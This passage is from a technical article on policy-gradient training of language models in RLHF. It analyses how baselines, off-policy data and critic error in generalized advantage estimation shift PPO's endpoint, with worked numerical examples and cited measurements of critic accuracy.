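where the gradient on the right treats φ as fixed. Tucker and colleagues explain that an algorithm can still use such a baseline if it adds this term back. Without the correction, subtracting φ has the same effect as subtracting it from the reward. For a policy that chooses whole responses, training then settles where log(π/π_ref) equals (r − φ)/β plus a constant. If φ predicts the reward perfectly, the endpoint is the reference policy.

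A small coding error could produce this failure in a language model. Suppose a λ = 1 implementation reads the critic after token y_t instead of before it. If the critic is exact, it now subtracts everything the token contributed to the expected future return, leaving on average only the token's own KL penalty. For a tabular policy, the relative probabilities of ordinary tokens return to those of π_ref. Training can still change when the model stops, because the end-of-sequence token alone still receives the reward. This error does more damage than using a random critic read at the correct position.

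Several research groups proposed token-dependent baselines (action-dependent, in general terminology) to reduce noise further without adding bias. Tucker and colleagues found that learned versions gave about the same noise as ordinary baselines on their robot-control tasks. They then examined the published code for three of the methods and found that implementation choices had biased the gradients. These choices were crucial to the reported gains, so the good benchmark results were not evidence that the methods were unbiased.

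Bootstrapping breaks the same condition, because the critic's prediction at a later position depends on the token sampled at this one. A group average that includes the response's own return breaks it too, but by Lambert's formula, the resulting advantage estimate is the leave-one-out estimate multiplied by (G−1)/G.

### Responses from an older policy

The second condition often fails because generating and scoring responses is slow. To keep their hardware busy, asynchronous systems train on responses from an outdated copy of the model, and some reuse each batch for many updates. Let μ be the policy that generated the responses. The average of ∇log π over responses from μ is zero only if the two policies agree. Otherwise, it points in the same direction as supervised training on μ's responses, which makes π more like μ.

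Lowering the baseline by δ therefore also trains the policy to imitate the older policy with strength δ, and raising it pushes the policy away from the older one. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) both derive this decomposition.

In the two-response example, suppose the untrained reference policy generates all the responses while the KL penalty always uses the current policy's probabilities. Setting the expected update to zero gives these endpoints:

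| Baseline | Endpoint probability of A, responses from π_ref | Endpoint probability of A, fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.447 | 0.649 |
| 0.2 (value of π_ref) | 0.532 | 0.649 |
| 0.412 (value of π*) | 0.649 | 0.649 |
| 0.6 | 0.748 | 0.649 |

A baseline of 0.2 is exactly accurate for the policy that generated the responses, but it leads to the wrong endpoint because only the optimal value gives π*.

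Importance weights can make the baseline neutral again. Multiplying each update by π(y|x)/μ(y|x) turns an average over μ into an average over π, so the original proof applies. But the weight for a whole response is a product of one ratio per token, and Cao and colleagues note that its variance typically grows exponentially with length. PPO instead weights each token by its own ratio, which cancels the baseline but does not correct for how the older policy continued the response. Clipping breaks this cancellation because it removes tokens according to the sign of the estimated advantage, which a baseline error can reverse.

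Cao and colleagues prove that an update with one weight per response and a baseline that depends only on the prompt can keep π* as an endpoint in just two ways. It can use the full importance weight at π*, or it can use regularised returns with a baseline that equals the optimal value when the policy reaches π*. A group's average regularised return meets this baseline requirement whatever policy generated the responses, because all returns are equal at π*. This works only if the algorithm recalculates the KL penalty using the current policy, because penalties stored when the responses were generated would not make the returns equal at π*.

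Without a KL penalty, the baseline has an even larger effect. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) analyse a tabular policy trained on responses from a fixed μ without importance weights in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. If the baseline is below μ's average reward, the policy converges to one that earns at least as much as μ and typically keeps many different responses. Once the baseline reaches that average, the policy usually collapses to a single response, which may not be the best one. In their simulation with 100 possible responses, the collapse occurred as the baseline crossed μ's average reward of 0.54, and repeated rounds of training with fresh copies of the policy did not undo it.

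They found a similar threshold when training Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems with eight responses per prompt. They updated the policy generating the responses only every 250 steps, and shifted the group-average baseline by between −0.5 and 0.3. Accuracy tended to improve as the shift approached zero from below, but training collapsed when the shift was zero or positive. In a further test with seven runs at each setting, every run with no shift collapsed, while training with a shift of −0.1 remained stable.

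A shift in the baseline can considerably change the relative weight of successes and failures. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the weights for rewards of 0 and 1. On a prompt that the model solves 90 per cent of the time, lowering the baseline by 0.1 doubles the weight on each success, from 0.1 to 0.2, and reduces the weight on each failure from 0.9 to 0.8. These changes cancel on average when the responses are sampled from the current policy.

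A KL penalty raises the threshold above which an overestimated baseline makes π* unstable. Suppose a tabular policy trains on responses generated by a fixed π*. The expected update at π* is zero for any baseline. But if the policy strays slightly, the penalty pulls it back with a strength proportional to β, while a baseline that is too high by e pushes it further away with a strength proportional to e. Small deviations therefore grow whenever e is greater than β. At β = 0.05, an overestimate of 0.1 would make π* unstable. With β = 0, the threshold is zero, as Arnal and colleagues found. Frequently refreshing the policy that generates the responses gives deviations less time to grow.

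*ASymPO* (2026) treats this as a practical problem in asynchronous training and attributes instability to a broken cancellation between positive and negative advantages. The advantages sum to zero within a group, but once the current policy has moved away from the one that generated the responses, the positive and negative sides can contribute unequally to the loss. Cao and colleagues also find that a deliberately low baseline can be useful when the available responses cover only part of what the model might write, because the added imitation discourages the model from moving into regions with little data. The low baseline moves the endpoint away from π*, but in their analysis this shift can shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts.

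## How generalized advantage estimation lets critic error move the endpoint

The baseline proof covers only part of how GAE uses the critic. Unless λ is 1, GAE also bootstraps, replacing part of the observed return with the critic's predictions at later positions. This reduces noise, but errors in those predictions can make one token look better than another.

### The formula

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed GAE to train simulated robots to walk. They built it from the temporal-difference error, which measures how much a single step changed the estimated outcome:

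δ_t = r_t + V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

Here V̂ is the critic's prediction. In RLHF, r_t is minus the KL penalty on token t, plus the reward r(x,y) if t is the last token, T. There is no discount. Nothing remains to be earned after the response ends, so V̂(s_{T+1}) is zero by definition. GAE adds up these terms with weights that shrink by a factor of λ per token:

Â_t = δ_t + λ·δ_{t+1} + λ²·δ_{t+2} + … + λ^{T−t}·δ_T

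At λ = 0, only δ_t remains, so the estimate depends on the critic's prediction one token ahead. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel in pairs and leave the observed return minus V̂(s_t). *Limite 1B* (2026) writes out the formula for the case with no KL penalty in the return. In that case, δ_t is the change in the critic's prediction at every token except the last, and only δ_T contains the reward.

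Schulman and colleagues considered bias more dangerous than noise because bias can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. They also noted that discounting biases the gradient even if the critic is exact, whereas setting λ below 1 biases it only if the critic is inaccurate.

### What remains at the optimum

We can apply the zero-advantage test to find out whether GAE moves the endpoint. In text generation, the next state is the current text plus the chosen token, so, as *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) notes, the expected future reward after choosing a token is the value of the resulting text. With an exact critic, δ_t equals the token's true advantage without noise, and that advantage is zero at π*.

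Now let the critic predict V + e instead of V. The true values cancel out of each temporal-difference error at π*, leaving

δ_t = e(s_{t+1}) − e(s_t)

where e is zero after the response has ended. Substituting this into the GAE formula and collecting the terms for each position gives

Â_t = −e(s_t) + (1−λ)·Σ_{l≥1} λ^{l−1}·e(s_{t+l})

The first term, the error in the baseline, does not depend on the token at position t, so it averages out of the update. The second term, the bootstrapped error, is a weighted sum of the critic's errors at later positions, which can depend on that token. For a tabular policy, the expected update at π* is zero only if the average bootstrapped error at each position is the same for every possible next token. If it differs between tokens, which can happen only when λ < 1, the endpoint moves.

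At any other policy, the average estimate is the true advantage plus the same two error terms, because the true advantages of later tokens average to zero. As the policy approaches π*, the true advantages shrink but the errors need not, so the errors eventually determine the direction of the update.

Schulman and colleagues' reward-shaping interpretation also shows why λ matters. GAE adds V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t) to each token's reward, then discounts later rewards by λ. Without the discount, the additions would cancel along the rest of the response except for a baseline, so they would not change any advantages. Discounting with λ < 1 stops them from cancelling.

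Schulman and colleagues left open how a critic's error relates to error in the gradient. The endpoint depends less on the size of the critic's error than on how it varies between tokens. If all responses have the same length, a critic that is too high by 5 at every position leaves π* in place, but one that is too high by 0.1 only after one particular opening word moves it. Yet the squared-error loss used to train critics penalizes the first error 2,500 times as much at each affected position.

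### Errors divided by β

The effect is easiest to calculate for a frozen critic at λ = 0. The estimated advantages of the possible next tokens are equal when

π(y_t|s_t) ∝ π_ref(y_t|s_t)·exp(V̂(s_{t+1})/β)

with the actual reward in place of V̂ for a token that ends the response. This is the usual solution to a KL-penalised choice. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) gives the same formula with a general estimate of each token's value.

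If the critic were exact for π*, the formula would give π* itself, as the token-by-token factorisation in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) confirms. Writing the frozen prediction as the value under π* plus an error e, we get

π(y_t|s_t) ∝ π*(y_t|s_t)·exp(e(s_{t+1})/β)

At each position, the policy converges to the optimal distribution reweighted by exp(critic error / β). If β = 0.1 and the critic overrates one token by 0.1 relative to another, the policy's odds of choosing the overrated token over the other are about 2.7 times too high.

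Adding a value estimate to a frozen model's logits during generation produces the same kind of policy without any training. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) does this using values under the reference policy. A PPO run with a frozen critic and λ = 0 would only learn to imitate such a decoder.

Reaching π* requires different values from those under the reference policy. Suppose the first token is C or D, with equal probability under π_ref. C leads to a reward of 0.5, while D leads to a final choice between rewards of 1 and 0, again with equal probability under π_ref. A perfect critic for π_ref predicts 0.5 after either token. But at β = 0.1, π* almost always chooses the better ending after D, which makes the value of D about 0.93, and π* chooses D 98.7 per cent of the time. If the critic is frozen and λ = 0, the policy learns which ending to choose after D, because the last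 token receives the actual reward, but it keeps choosing C and D equally often.

Small errors can also accumulate over a long response. If e/β is small, each position increases the policy's KL distance from π* by about half the variance of e/β across the tokens the policy might choose there. With β = 0.1 and an error standard deviation of 0.01 across those tokens, each position adds 0.005. Over 1,000 tokens, that gives a KL distance of 5 and a shortfall of 0.5 in the objective, which is half the range of a reward between 0 and 1. The shortfall would usually be smaller, since language models are nearly certain of most of their tokens. If one position in ten offers a real choice, the shortfall is 0.05.

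### How λ and length interact

Suppose the first token is A or B, with equal probability under π_ref, and a fixed continuation follows each. The response starting with A has a reward of 0.60, and the one starting with B has a reward of 0.50. At β = 0.1, the log-odds of A under the optimal policy π* are (0.60 − 0.50)/0.1 = 1, so the probability of A is 0.731.

Now suppose the critic is frozen and predicts 0.55 at every position after either token. At λ = 0, the estimates contain no information about which token is better, and the policy's probability of A settles at 0.5. With a larger λ, the estimates keep part of the true difference between the tokens. If k tokens follow the first, the bootstrapped error removes a fraction 1 − λ^k of that difference, and the log-odds of A settle at λ^k instead of 1. The table gives the resulting probability of A.

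| Tokens after the first | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.721 | 0.729 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.645 | 0.712 | 0.729 | 0.731 |
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.519 | 0.647 | 0.721 | 0.731 |
| 200 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.694 | 0.731 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.591 | 0.731 |

Setting λ = 0.95 removes nearly all of the critic error's effect on the endpoint when one token follows the choice, but almost none of it when 200 tokens follow. The effect depends on how long the error persists rather than on response length itself. If the critic's predictions became exact from the second position after the choice onward, the probability of A would be 0.721 at any length.

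In this example, the critic weakens the reward's influence on the first token but leaves that token's own KL penalty at full strength. The effective β for the choice between A and B is therefore β/λ^k, which is about 2,850 instead of 0.1 when k = 200 and λ = 0.95. Choices near the end of a response keep an effective β close to the intended one, so no single retuned β could correct both the beginning and the end.

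Without a KL penalty, the same critic would only slow training. For any λ above 0, the estimated difference between A and B would still be slightly positive, so training would eventually favour A, although noise could easily hide it. A critic that ranked the two tokens in the wrong order would do more harm. If it predicted 0.50 after A and 0.60 after B, then at λ = 0.95 training would favour B whenever 14 or more tokens followed the choice, with or without a penalty.

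### Where the decaying reward goes

The final reward enters the estimate for an earlier token directly through δ_T, with weight λ^{T−t}. For a token 999 steps before the end, this weight is:

| λ | Direct weight of the final reward |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.99 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.999 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 |

Yuan and colleagues call this reward signal decay and write that early tokens cannot receive the reward model's signal. But the formula assigns the missing weight to the critic. Leaving out the KL penalties, we can rearrange it as

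Â_t = −V̂(s_t) + (1−λ)·Σ_{l=1}^{T−t} λ^{l−1}·V̂(s_{t+l}) + λ^{T−t}·r(x,y)

The weights on the later predictions and the reward always add up to 1, so a λ below 1 loses the signal from an early mistake only if the critic is wrong. Suppose a model makes a fatal algebra mistake at token 10 of a 1,000-token solution. An exact critic's prediction falls immediately, so δ_10 contains the whole drop, and token 10's advantage includes δ_10 at full weight for any λ. If the critic's prediction falls only when the wrong answer appears at the end, the drop gets almost no weight in token 10's advantage unless λ is very close to 1.

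A low λ is less risky when rewards arrive continuously. GAE gives little weight to temporal-difference errors more than about 1/(1−λ) steps ahead, which is 20 steps at λ = 0.95 and 100 at λ = 0.99. The walking robots in Schulman and colleagues' experiments earned reward at every 0.01-second step, mainly for forward speed, so even 20 steps included plenty of real reward. Even so, λ = 0 introduced too much bias, and the best results usually came from λ between 0.9 and 0.99. In RLHF, the reward arrives at the end of the response, so a 20-token window includes it only for the last 20 or so tokens.

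Defaults from robotics and games can therefore mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists λ = 0.95 as a common choice with low bias, but notes that the exact bias depends on trajectory length and the quality of the value function. With λ = 0.95, the final reward's direct weight in the first token's advantage estimate is less than 5 per cent even for short dialogue responses of about 60 tokens, the length in the experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues.

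One remedy is to adjust λ to the length of the response. *VAPO* (2025), a PPO-based method for long reasoning from ByteDance, sets λ = 1 − 1/(αl) for a response of l tokens, where α is a constant. For long responses, the weight of the reward in the first token's advantage estimate is then close to exp(−1/α), whatever the length. The estimates for short and long responses therefore depend on the critic to a similar degree, but that degree still depends on α. With α = 0.1, the reward's weight at the first token is about 0.00005, and a weight of 0.4 would require α to be about 1.1.

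*Le Critique* (2026) chooses λ = 0.999888 for a similar reason, so that the first token of an 8,192-token response keeps about 40 per cent of the final signal. It also points out that several earlier studies, including those by Ahmadian and by Yuan, compared λ = 1 only with values so small that the reward had almost no influence at their response lengths. These comparisons show what happens when training depends almost entirely on the critic, but they provide little evidence about values just below 1.

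### Does an arbitrary value function add bias?

Yuan and colleagues argue that GAE can use any value function without biasing the policy gradient. They use this to justify training the critic and the policy with different values of λ. If the argument were correct, critic error could never move the endpoint.

In their derivation, GAE is a weighted average of partial returns minus the critic's prediction at the current position. A partial return is the sum of the rewards over some number of tokens plus the critic's prediction at the position where it stops. They drop the subtracted prediction, which is valid because it is an ordinary baseline, and conclude that the choice of value function does not matter. But the predictions at the ends of the partial returns remain in the formula, and they depend on the token being evaluated.

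The example with A and B is a counterexample. A critic that predicts 0.55 everywhere lowers the probability of A from 0.731 to 0.645 at λ = 0.95 when ten tokens follow. The conclusion holds for λ = 1, where only the complete return remains. It also holds for an exact critic, but then the value function is not arbitrary.

On a more generous reading, "additional" bias means bias beyond what a critic trained with the policy's own λ would cause. Training the critic on complete returns could well make it more accurate, which would reduce the bias. The recommendation of λ = 1 for the critic and 0.95 for the policy would then rest on the critic's accuracy rather than on the algebra. With λ = 0.95 for the policy, nearly all the weight at early tokens of a long response still falls on the critic. *VAPO*, published about a month later by the same ByteDance group, describes GAE with this setting as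 dominated by potentially biased terms, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim.

### Stopping or continuing

A critic that makes the same error on every unfinished response can still bias the choice between continuing and stopping. The error is the same for every ordinary token but different for the end-of-sequence token, because ending the response replaces the critic's prediction with the actual reward, which has no error.

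Suppose a frozen critic rates every unfinished response too low by u, compared with its value under π*. At λ = 0, continuing leads to a state that the critic underrates and ending does not, so the odds of ending are too high by a factor of exp(u/β) at every position. The relative probabilities of the other tokens stay the same. If the optimal policy ends with probability 0.01 at each position, its responses average 100 tokens, and with β = 0.1 the critic's error changes the length as follows:

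| Error on unfinished responses | Probability of ending at each token | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.0037 | 270 |
| 0 | 0.0100 | 100 |
| −0.1 | 0.0267 | 37 |
| −0.2 | 0.0695 | 14 |

This can happen even if the reward does not favour any length. An error of 0.2 on a reward scale from 0 to 1 would hardly look alarming in a plot of the critic's loss, but here it cuts the average response to a seventh of its proper length.

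Raising λ to 0.95 gives little protection against critic error. The error on a continuing token is −u·(1−λ^k), where k is the number of tokens still to come. At the optimal policy in this example, it averages 84 per cent of the full error at λ = 0.95 and 9 per cent at λ = 0.999.

This probably explains the shortening that Yuan and colleagues observed when they initialised the critic from a reward model. Their reward came from a program that checked the final answer and was unlikely to prefer short responses. They attributed the shortening to the inflated advantages of early tokens, but an excess shared equally by all tokens at a position acts like a baseline error and averages out on fresh responses. A difference in the excess between ending and continuing does not average out. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, which weakens the cancellation, so the shared excess may also have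 contributed.

A similar difference before the end-of-sequence token could favour tokens that move towards a conclusion. A reward model that scores incomplete responses lower would tend to score a summary of the result above the start of a second attempt. Their runs also used no KL penalty, so nothing pulled the policy back towards the original model's longer responses.

### The error-floor theorem

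These examples all assume a particular pattern of error, whereas the convergence guarantee by Cen and colleagues applies to any pattern up to a given size. Their theorem covers the tabular natural policy gradient in a problem with a discount factor γ below 1, rewards between 0 and 1 and an entropy bonus of weight τ, which plays the role of β. At every step, the algorithm uses estimates of Q, the expected return from taking an action and then following the current policy. If no estimate is off by more than δ for any state and action, and the step size η is at most (1−γ)/τ, then

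max |log π_{t+1} − log π*| ≤ (2/τ)·[(1−ητ)^t·C₁ + C₂]

C₂ = (2δ/(1−γ))·(1 + γ/(ητ))

Here π* is the optimal policy for the entropy-regularised problem, and the maximum runs over all states and actions. C₁ depends only on the starting point, and its contribution shrinks by a constant factor per step, as it would with exact values. C₂ is the error floor. Dividing it by τ converts an error in values into an error in log-probabilities, as dividing e by β does in the frozen-critic formula. A matching bound for the Q-values has the same floor without the division by τ.

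The theorem's bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee for a language model. With the largest allowed step, the bound on the log-probability error tends to 4δ/(τ(1−γ)²). For δ = 0.01, τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, which corresponds to looking about 100 tokens ahead, the bound is 4,000, and practically any policy satisfies it. RLHF uses γ = 1, for which the bound is infinite.

Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty is a smaller obstacle. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* describes the theory for KL penalties as a straightforward extension of the theory for entropy. The missing discount is also manageable if responses have a maximum length. If a frozen critic at λ = 0 has errors of at most δ relative to the values under π*, the formula above limits the error in each token's log-probability to 2δ/β and the total over T tokens to 2δT/β. With δ = 0.01, β = 0.1 and 100 tokens, the total limit is 20,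 which is large, but it grows only in proportion to the length.

The theorem also does not separate critic error from sampling noise. At λ = 1, a single response might return 0 or 1 when the true value is 0.5, so the estimate is off by 0.5 even though its average is correct and the endpoint does not move.

Cayci, He and Srikant (2021), in *Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Linear Function Approximation*, extend the analysis to policies that compute their logits from a limited set of features, so that changing one probability also changes others. They prove that the KL distance between the best policy of this kind and the current one, averaged over the states that the best policy visits, falls at a steady rate to a floor of

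√(C*·ε)/τ

Here ε is the mean squared error in fitting the values with the policy's features, and τ is still the entropy weight. The floor is therefore proportional to the typical size of the error, and dividing by τ again makes it larger. The proof assumes that the features are sufficiently varied and that C*, a measure of coverage, stays finite throughout training. C* bounds the mean squared ratio between how often the best policy and the current policy visit each state and take each action.

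This result assumes exact values apart from the fitting error. For a variant that averages and clips its updates, Cayci and colleagues add the critic's mean squared error under the square root. Their bound includes a factor of 1/p_min, where p_min is the smallest probability the policy gives any action during training. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, p_min is at most 1/100,000, so with a typical critic error of 0.01, the bound cannot guarantee a shortfall below 4,000. Like the tabular bound, it is far too loose to use as a numerical estimate.

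Replacing the worst-case error with an average brings the theory closer to practice, because squared-error training limits the critic's average error on the responses that the policy currently writes. The coverage condition matters because this average gives little weight to responses that the policy rarely writes. If the best policy would give a response a probability of 0.3 and the current policy gives it one in a million, that response alone raises the mean squared ratio to 90,000 and the floor by a factor of 300. The critic could have a low average error and still be badly wrong about the responses that the policy should learn to produce.

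## Whether a critic that keeps learning removes its own bias

The critics in the preceding examples were frozen, but PPO updates its critic after every batch, so an error that pulls the policy away from π* might disappear as training continues. If such errors always disappeared, critic error would only slow training, even with λ below 1.

### The argument for temporary bias

Generation only adds tokens, so the value of a partial response depends only on the choices the policy makes later. Suppose the policy and the critic are both tables with separate entries for every partial response. At the last token the policy receives the actual reward, so it learns the right probabilities there whatever the critic predicts. Once those probabilities settle, the average return from the previous position settles too, and the critic can learn it. The policy then learns the right probabilities there, and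 so on back to the first token. The policy and the critic therefore both stop changing only when the policy is π*.

In the earlier example with first tokens C and D, a frozen critic that was accurate for π_ref kept the policy choosing C and D equally often. If the critic keeps learning, its prediction after D rises from 0.5 to about 0.93 as the policy learns to choose the better ending. The probability of D then rises to the optimal 98.7 per cent.

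Applying this argument to a language model takes four assumptions:

- The critic can represent the true values.
- It learns them faster than the policy changes them.
- The policy keeps producing the responses that the critic misjudges.
- The critic's training targets are correct on average.

Two classic results show how far theory can relax or sharpen these assumptions. Sutton, McAllester, Singh and Mansour (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that a critic doesn't have to represent the true values exactly. Let Q be the true expected return after choosing a token and Q̂ the critic's estimate of it. The critic's error changes the expected update by

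E_π[(Q̂ − Q)·∇log π]

A critic with weights w that minimises its squared error satisfies

E_π[(Q̂ − Q)·∇_w Q̂] = 0

If the critic's gradient, ∇_w Q̂, equals ∇log π, the critic's remaining error has no effect on the expected policy update. Sutton and colleagues call such a critic compatible with the policy. It needs as many weights as the policy. The usual critic in RLHF is a separate network that outputs a single number, and its remaining error is not guaranteed to cancel.

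*Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Konda and Tsitsiklis, 2000) analyses a policy and a compatible critic that learn together. The proof requires the policy's step size to become negligible relative to the critic's, so that the policy is almost stationary while the critic learns. If the critic uses λ = 1, the true gradient repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero. For λ below 1, the proof guarantees only that the gradient falls below any chosen tolerance if λ is close enough to 1. Continued learning therefore does not fully remove the effect of bootstrapping, even in this favourable setting.

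### How accurate trained critics are

Researchers doubted learned critics before PPO was used for reasoning in language models. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, tested critics on simulated walking robots. The critics predicted their training targets well, even on new data, but were off by about 50 per cent from the true values. The targets came from GAE, so they included the critic's own earlier predictions. The critics were still useful as baselines, since agents trained without one earned just over a tenth as much reward.

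Language models allow a more direct test, because a researcher can restart generation from any partial response. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) generated 256 continuations from each reasoning step and took the share with correct answers as the true value, with a standard error of at most about 0.03. They examined PPO critics for models that solve mathematics problems, among them the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath. On the MATH dataset, the share of that model's critic predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to only 65 per cent. The critic often rated hopeless partial solutions as promising, and vice versa.

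They also sampled five next steps from the same starting point and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than the 20 per cent expected by chance. Some of the five were probably almost tied, since many steps hardly affect the outcome. But ties can't explain the whole failure, because averaging over just nine continuations identified the best step far more often.

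These critics scored well on explained variance, the standard measure of critic quality. It is 1 minus the variance of the critic's errors divided by the variance of the values it should predict, and it ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. A critic can score this well by learning only which problems are hard. Suppose that true values vary between problems with a standard deviation of 0.4, and between the possible next steps within a problem with a standard deviation of 0.1. A critic that knows only the difficulty of each problem explains 0.16/0.17, or 94 per cent, of the variance. But it has no information about the differences between next steps, which are the differences that can move the endpoint.

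Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found this pattern in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They estimated values from 128 to 256 continuations at 19 intermediate points in each of 64 responses. These estimates often jumped from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. During training, the critic got better at distinguishing correct from incorrect responses, but its predictions within each response became flatter.

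They trace this flatness partly to the critic's loss. With λ = 1 and a reward only at the end, every token in a response has the same target R. If v_t is the prediction at position t and v̄ is the average prediction over the response, the loss splits into two parts:

(1/T)·Σ_t (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T)·Σ_t (v_t − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation within a response. Still, averaged over all the responses that could follow a given prefix, the squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the true value. But training usually visits a long prefix only once and observes one outcome, 0 or 1. Distinguishing a value of 0.5 from one of 0.6 by outcomes alone would take about 200 continuations of each of the two prefixes. The critic therefore has to generalise from other responses, and nearly flat predictions already achieve a fairly low loss.

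Li and colleagues then applied the loss at only three or four well-spaced positions per response. The critic's errors shrank, and the model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6 to 45.6. When they used three random positions instead, the model scored only 36.6, although the variance penalty was limited to just as few predictions. Limiting the penalty is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the improvement, and the choice of positions evidently matters.

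In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic fails because the policy keeps changing or because it doesn't learn the values even when the policy is fixed. They checked whether the critic predicted the direction in which the value changed between points in a response. During PPO training, its accuracy fell from 50.3 to 45.9 per cent, where guessing would give 50. They then froze the policy, so the true values stayed fixed, and trained new critics on its responses. A standard critic still scored only 50.5 per cent, and 51.2 per cent after they excluded changes that were small relative to the sampling noise.

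Their alternative critic outputs an increment at each token and sums the increments to get a value. Its accuracy was 52.7 per cent with the frozen policy and 53.9 per cent on the clearer changes. In full training runs, it raised mathematics scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO for two model sizes. An accuracy gain of two or three points seems too small to fully explain that improvement, so the new critic may also help in ways that this test doesn't measure.

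Standard critics do better on other tests. In *Privy to the Foil* (2026), a PPO critic ranked pairs of partial responses correctly about 78 per cent of the time at the final position, while a critic with privileged information reached 94 per cent. The PPO critic's errors also grew as the response progressed, as Kazemnejad and colleagues had found. Ranking two partial responses appears to be easier for a critic than finding the step where one went wrong.

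It is unclear whether standard critics cannot represent the missing differences or just don't learn them in the available time. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that generative critics had substantially lower error than standard ones at every model size tested. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) gave the critic the reference answer, which the policy never sees. Because the problem determines the answer, giving it to the critic doesn't change the true values, but it makes them easier to predict. Explained variance rose and training sped up. Both results suggest that much of the error comes from how critics learn, and that training a standard critic for longer would be an inefficient way to remove it.

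When λ is below 1, a flat critic weakens the reward's influence on early choices, and a critic that mistakes a rise in value for a fall, or the reverse, can favour the worse token. Both errors appear in the measurements, and neither disappeared during the runs.

### Keeping up with a changing policy

A critic that learns slowly lags behind the true values as the policy changes. If a true value rises by 0.001 per training step and the critic closes 1 per cent of the gap at each step, its prediction trails by about 0.1. The lag disappears when the policy stops changing, so in the tabular case it does not change the policy that training converges to, but it can still push the policy in a bad direction during training.

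The usual remedy is to give the critic a higher learning rate than the policy. *T1* (2026), which trains models to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, sets the critic's rate at 15 times the policy's. In related runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the ratio from 10 to 20 improved the critic's explained variance from −39 to 0.11. At −39, the variance of the critic's errors was 40 times that of the returns, so a constant prediction would have been much better. At 0.11, most of the variation was still unexplained. Konda and Tsitsiklis's proof also assumes that the ratio grows without limit, whereas these ratios are fixed.

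*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) tests both a frozen critic and one refitted after every policy update. Unlike in PPO, the policy learns directly from the critic's gradient, which probably makes critic errors more damaging. With a frozen critic, the policy learned to exploit the critic's errors within a few hundred updates, and a better initial critic did not prevent this. Refitting kept the critic's predictions in a realistic range, but on one of the four tasks, one version of the critic still fell behind the policy, and performance declined.

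These results support part of the argument that the bias is temporary. A critic that keeps learning corrects large errors that a frozen one would leave in place. But tracking the policy as it changes is not enough to remove the bias. When Wang and colleagues froze the policy, their standard critic still did not learn the local differences.

### Responses that the policy stops writing

A critic learns only from the responses that the policy produces. The policy produces overrated responses more often and underrated ones less often, so the observed returns correct overestimates faster than underestimates.

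Suppose the critic in the C and D example correctly predicts 0.5 after C but wrongly predicts 0 after D. At λ = 0, the policy moves towards choosing D only about once in 150 responses if β = 0.1, and once in 22,000 if β = 0.05. The KL penalty keeps D's probability above zero, so the critic will eventually learn D's true value, but perhaps not within any practical run. Without a penalty, D's probability keeps falling for as long as the error lasts.

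Yuan and colleagues observed a collapse in response length that shows how much damage an early error can do. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen examples of long reasoning and then ran PPO with λ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The critic kept learning throughout, at twice the policy's learning rate, but this did not prevent the collapse.

Training the critic first, while the policy stayed frozen, did prevent it. The critic learned from complete returns until its predictions matched the initial policy. Its loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the slower phase as the critic learning which tokens are better. In one comparison, the policy scored 20.6 on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) when the critic was first trained for 50 steps, 30.1 with 100 steps and 25.1 with 150. They suggest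 that training for 150 steps caused overfitting.

*VAPO* repeats this test with a stronger recipe, starting from the same base model without the reasoning examples. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024. Without the critic's preparation, responses collapsed again and the score never rose above about 11, even though the critic learned from complete returns throughout training. Further learning should correct this kind of initial error, but the run did not recover.

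A temporary error in the critic can thus have a lasting effect on the policy. Suppose a short solution and a long one are both correct, and for the first 500 steps the critic's errors give the short one an extra advantage of 0.1. With natural gradient steps of size 0.02 and no KL penalty, the log-odds of the short solution rise by 1, which multiplies its odds by 2.7. Because the rewards are equal, this shift remains after the critic becomes accurate. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.05, the log-odds rise by 0.79 over the first 500 steps, and 1,000 further steps without critic error reduce the shift to 0.29.

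Yuan and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so there was no tilted optimum for their runs to fall short of. A penalty might have let the policy recover its long reasoning, but they did not test this.

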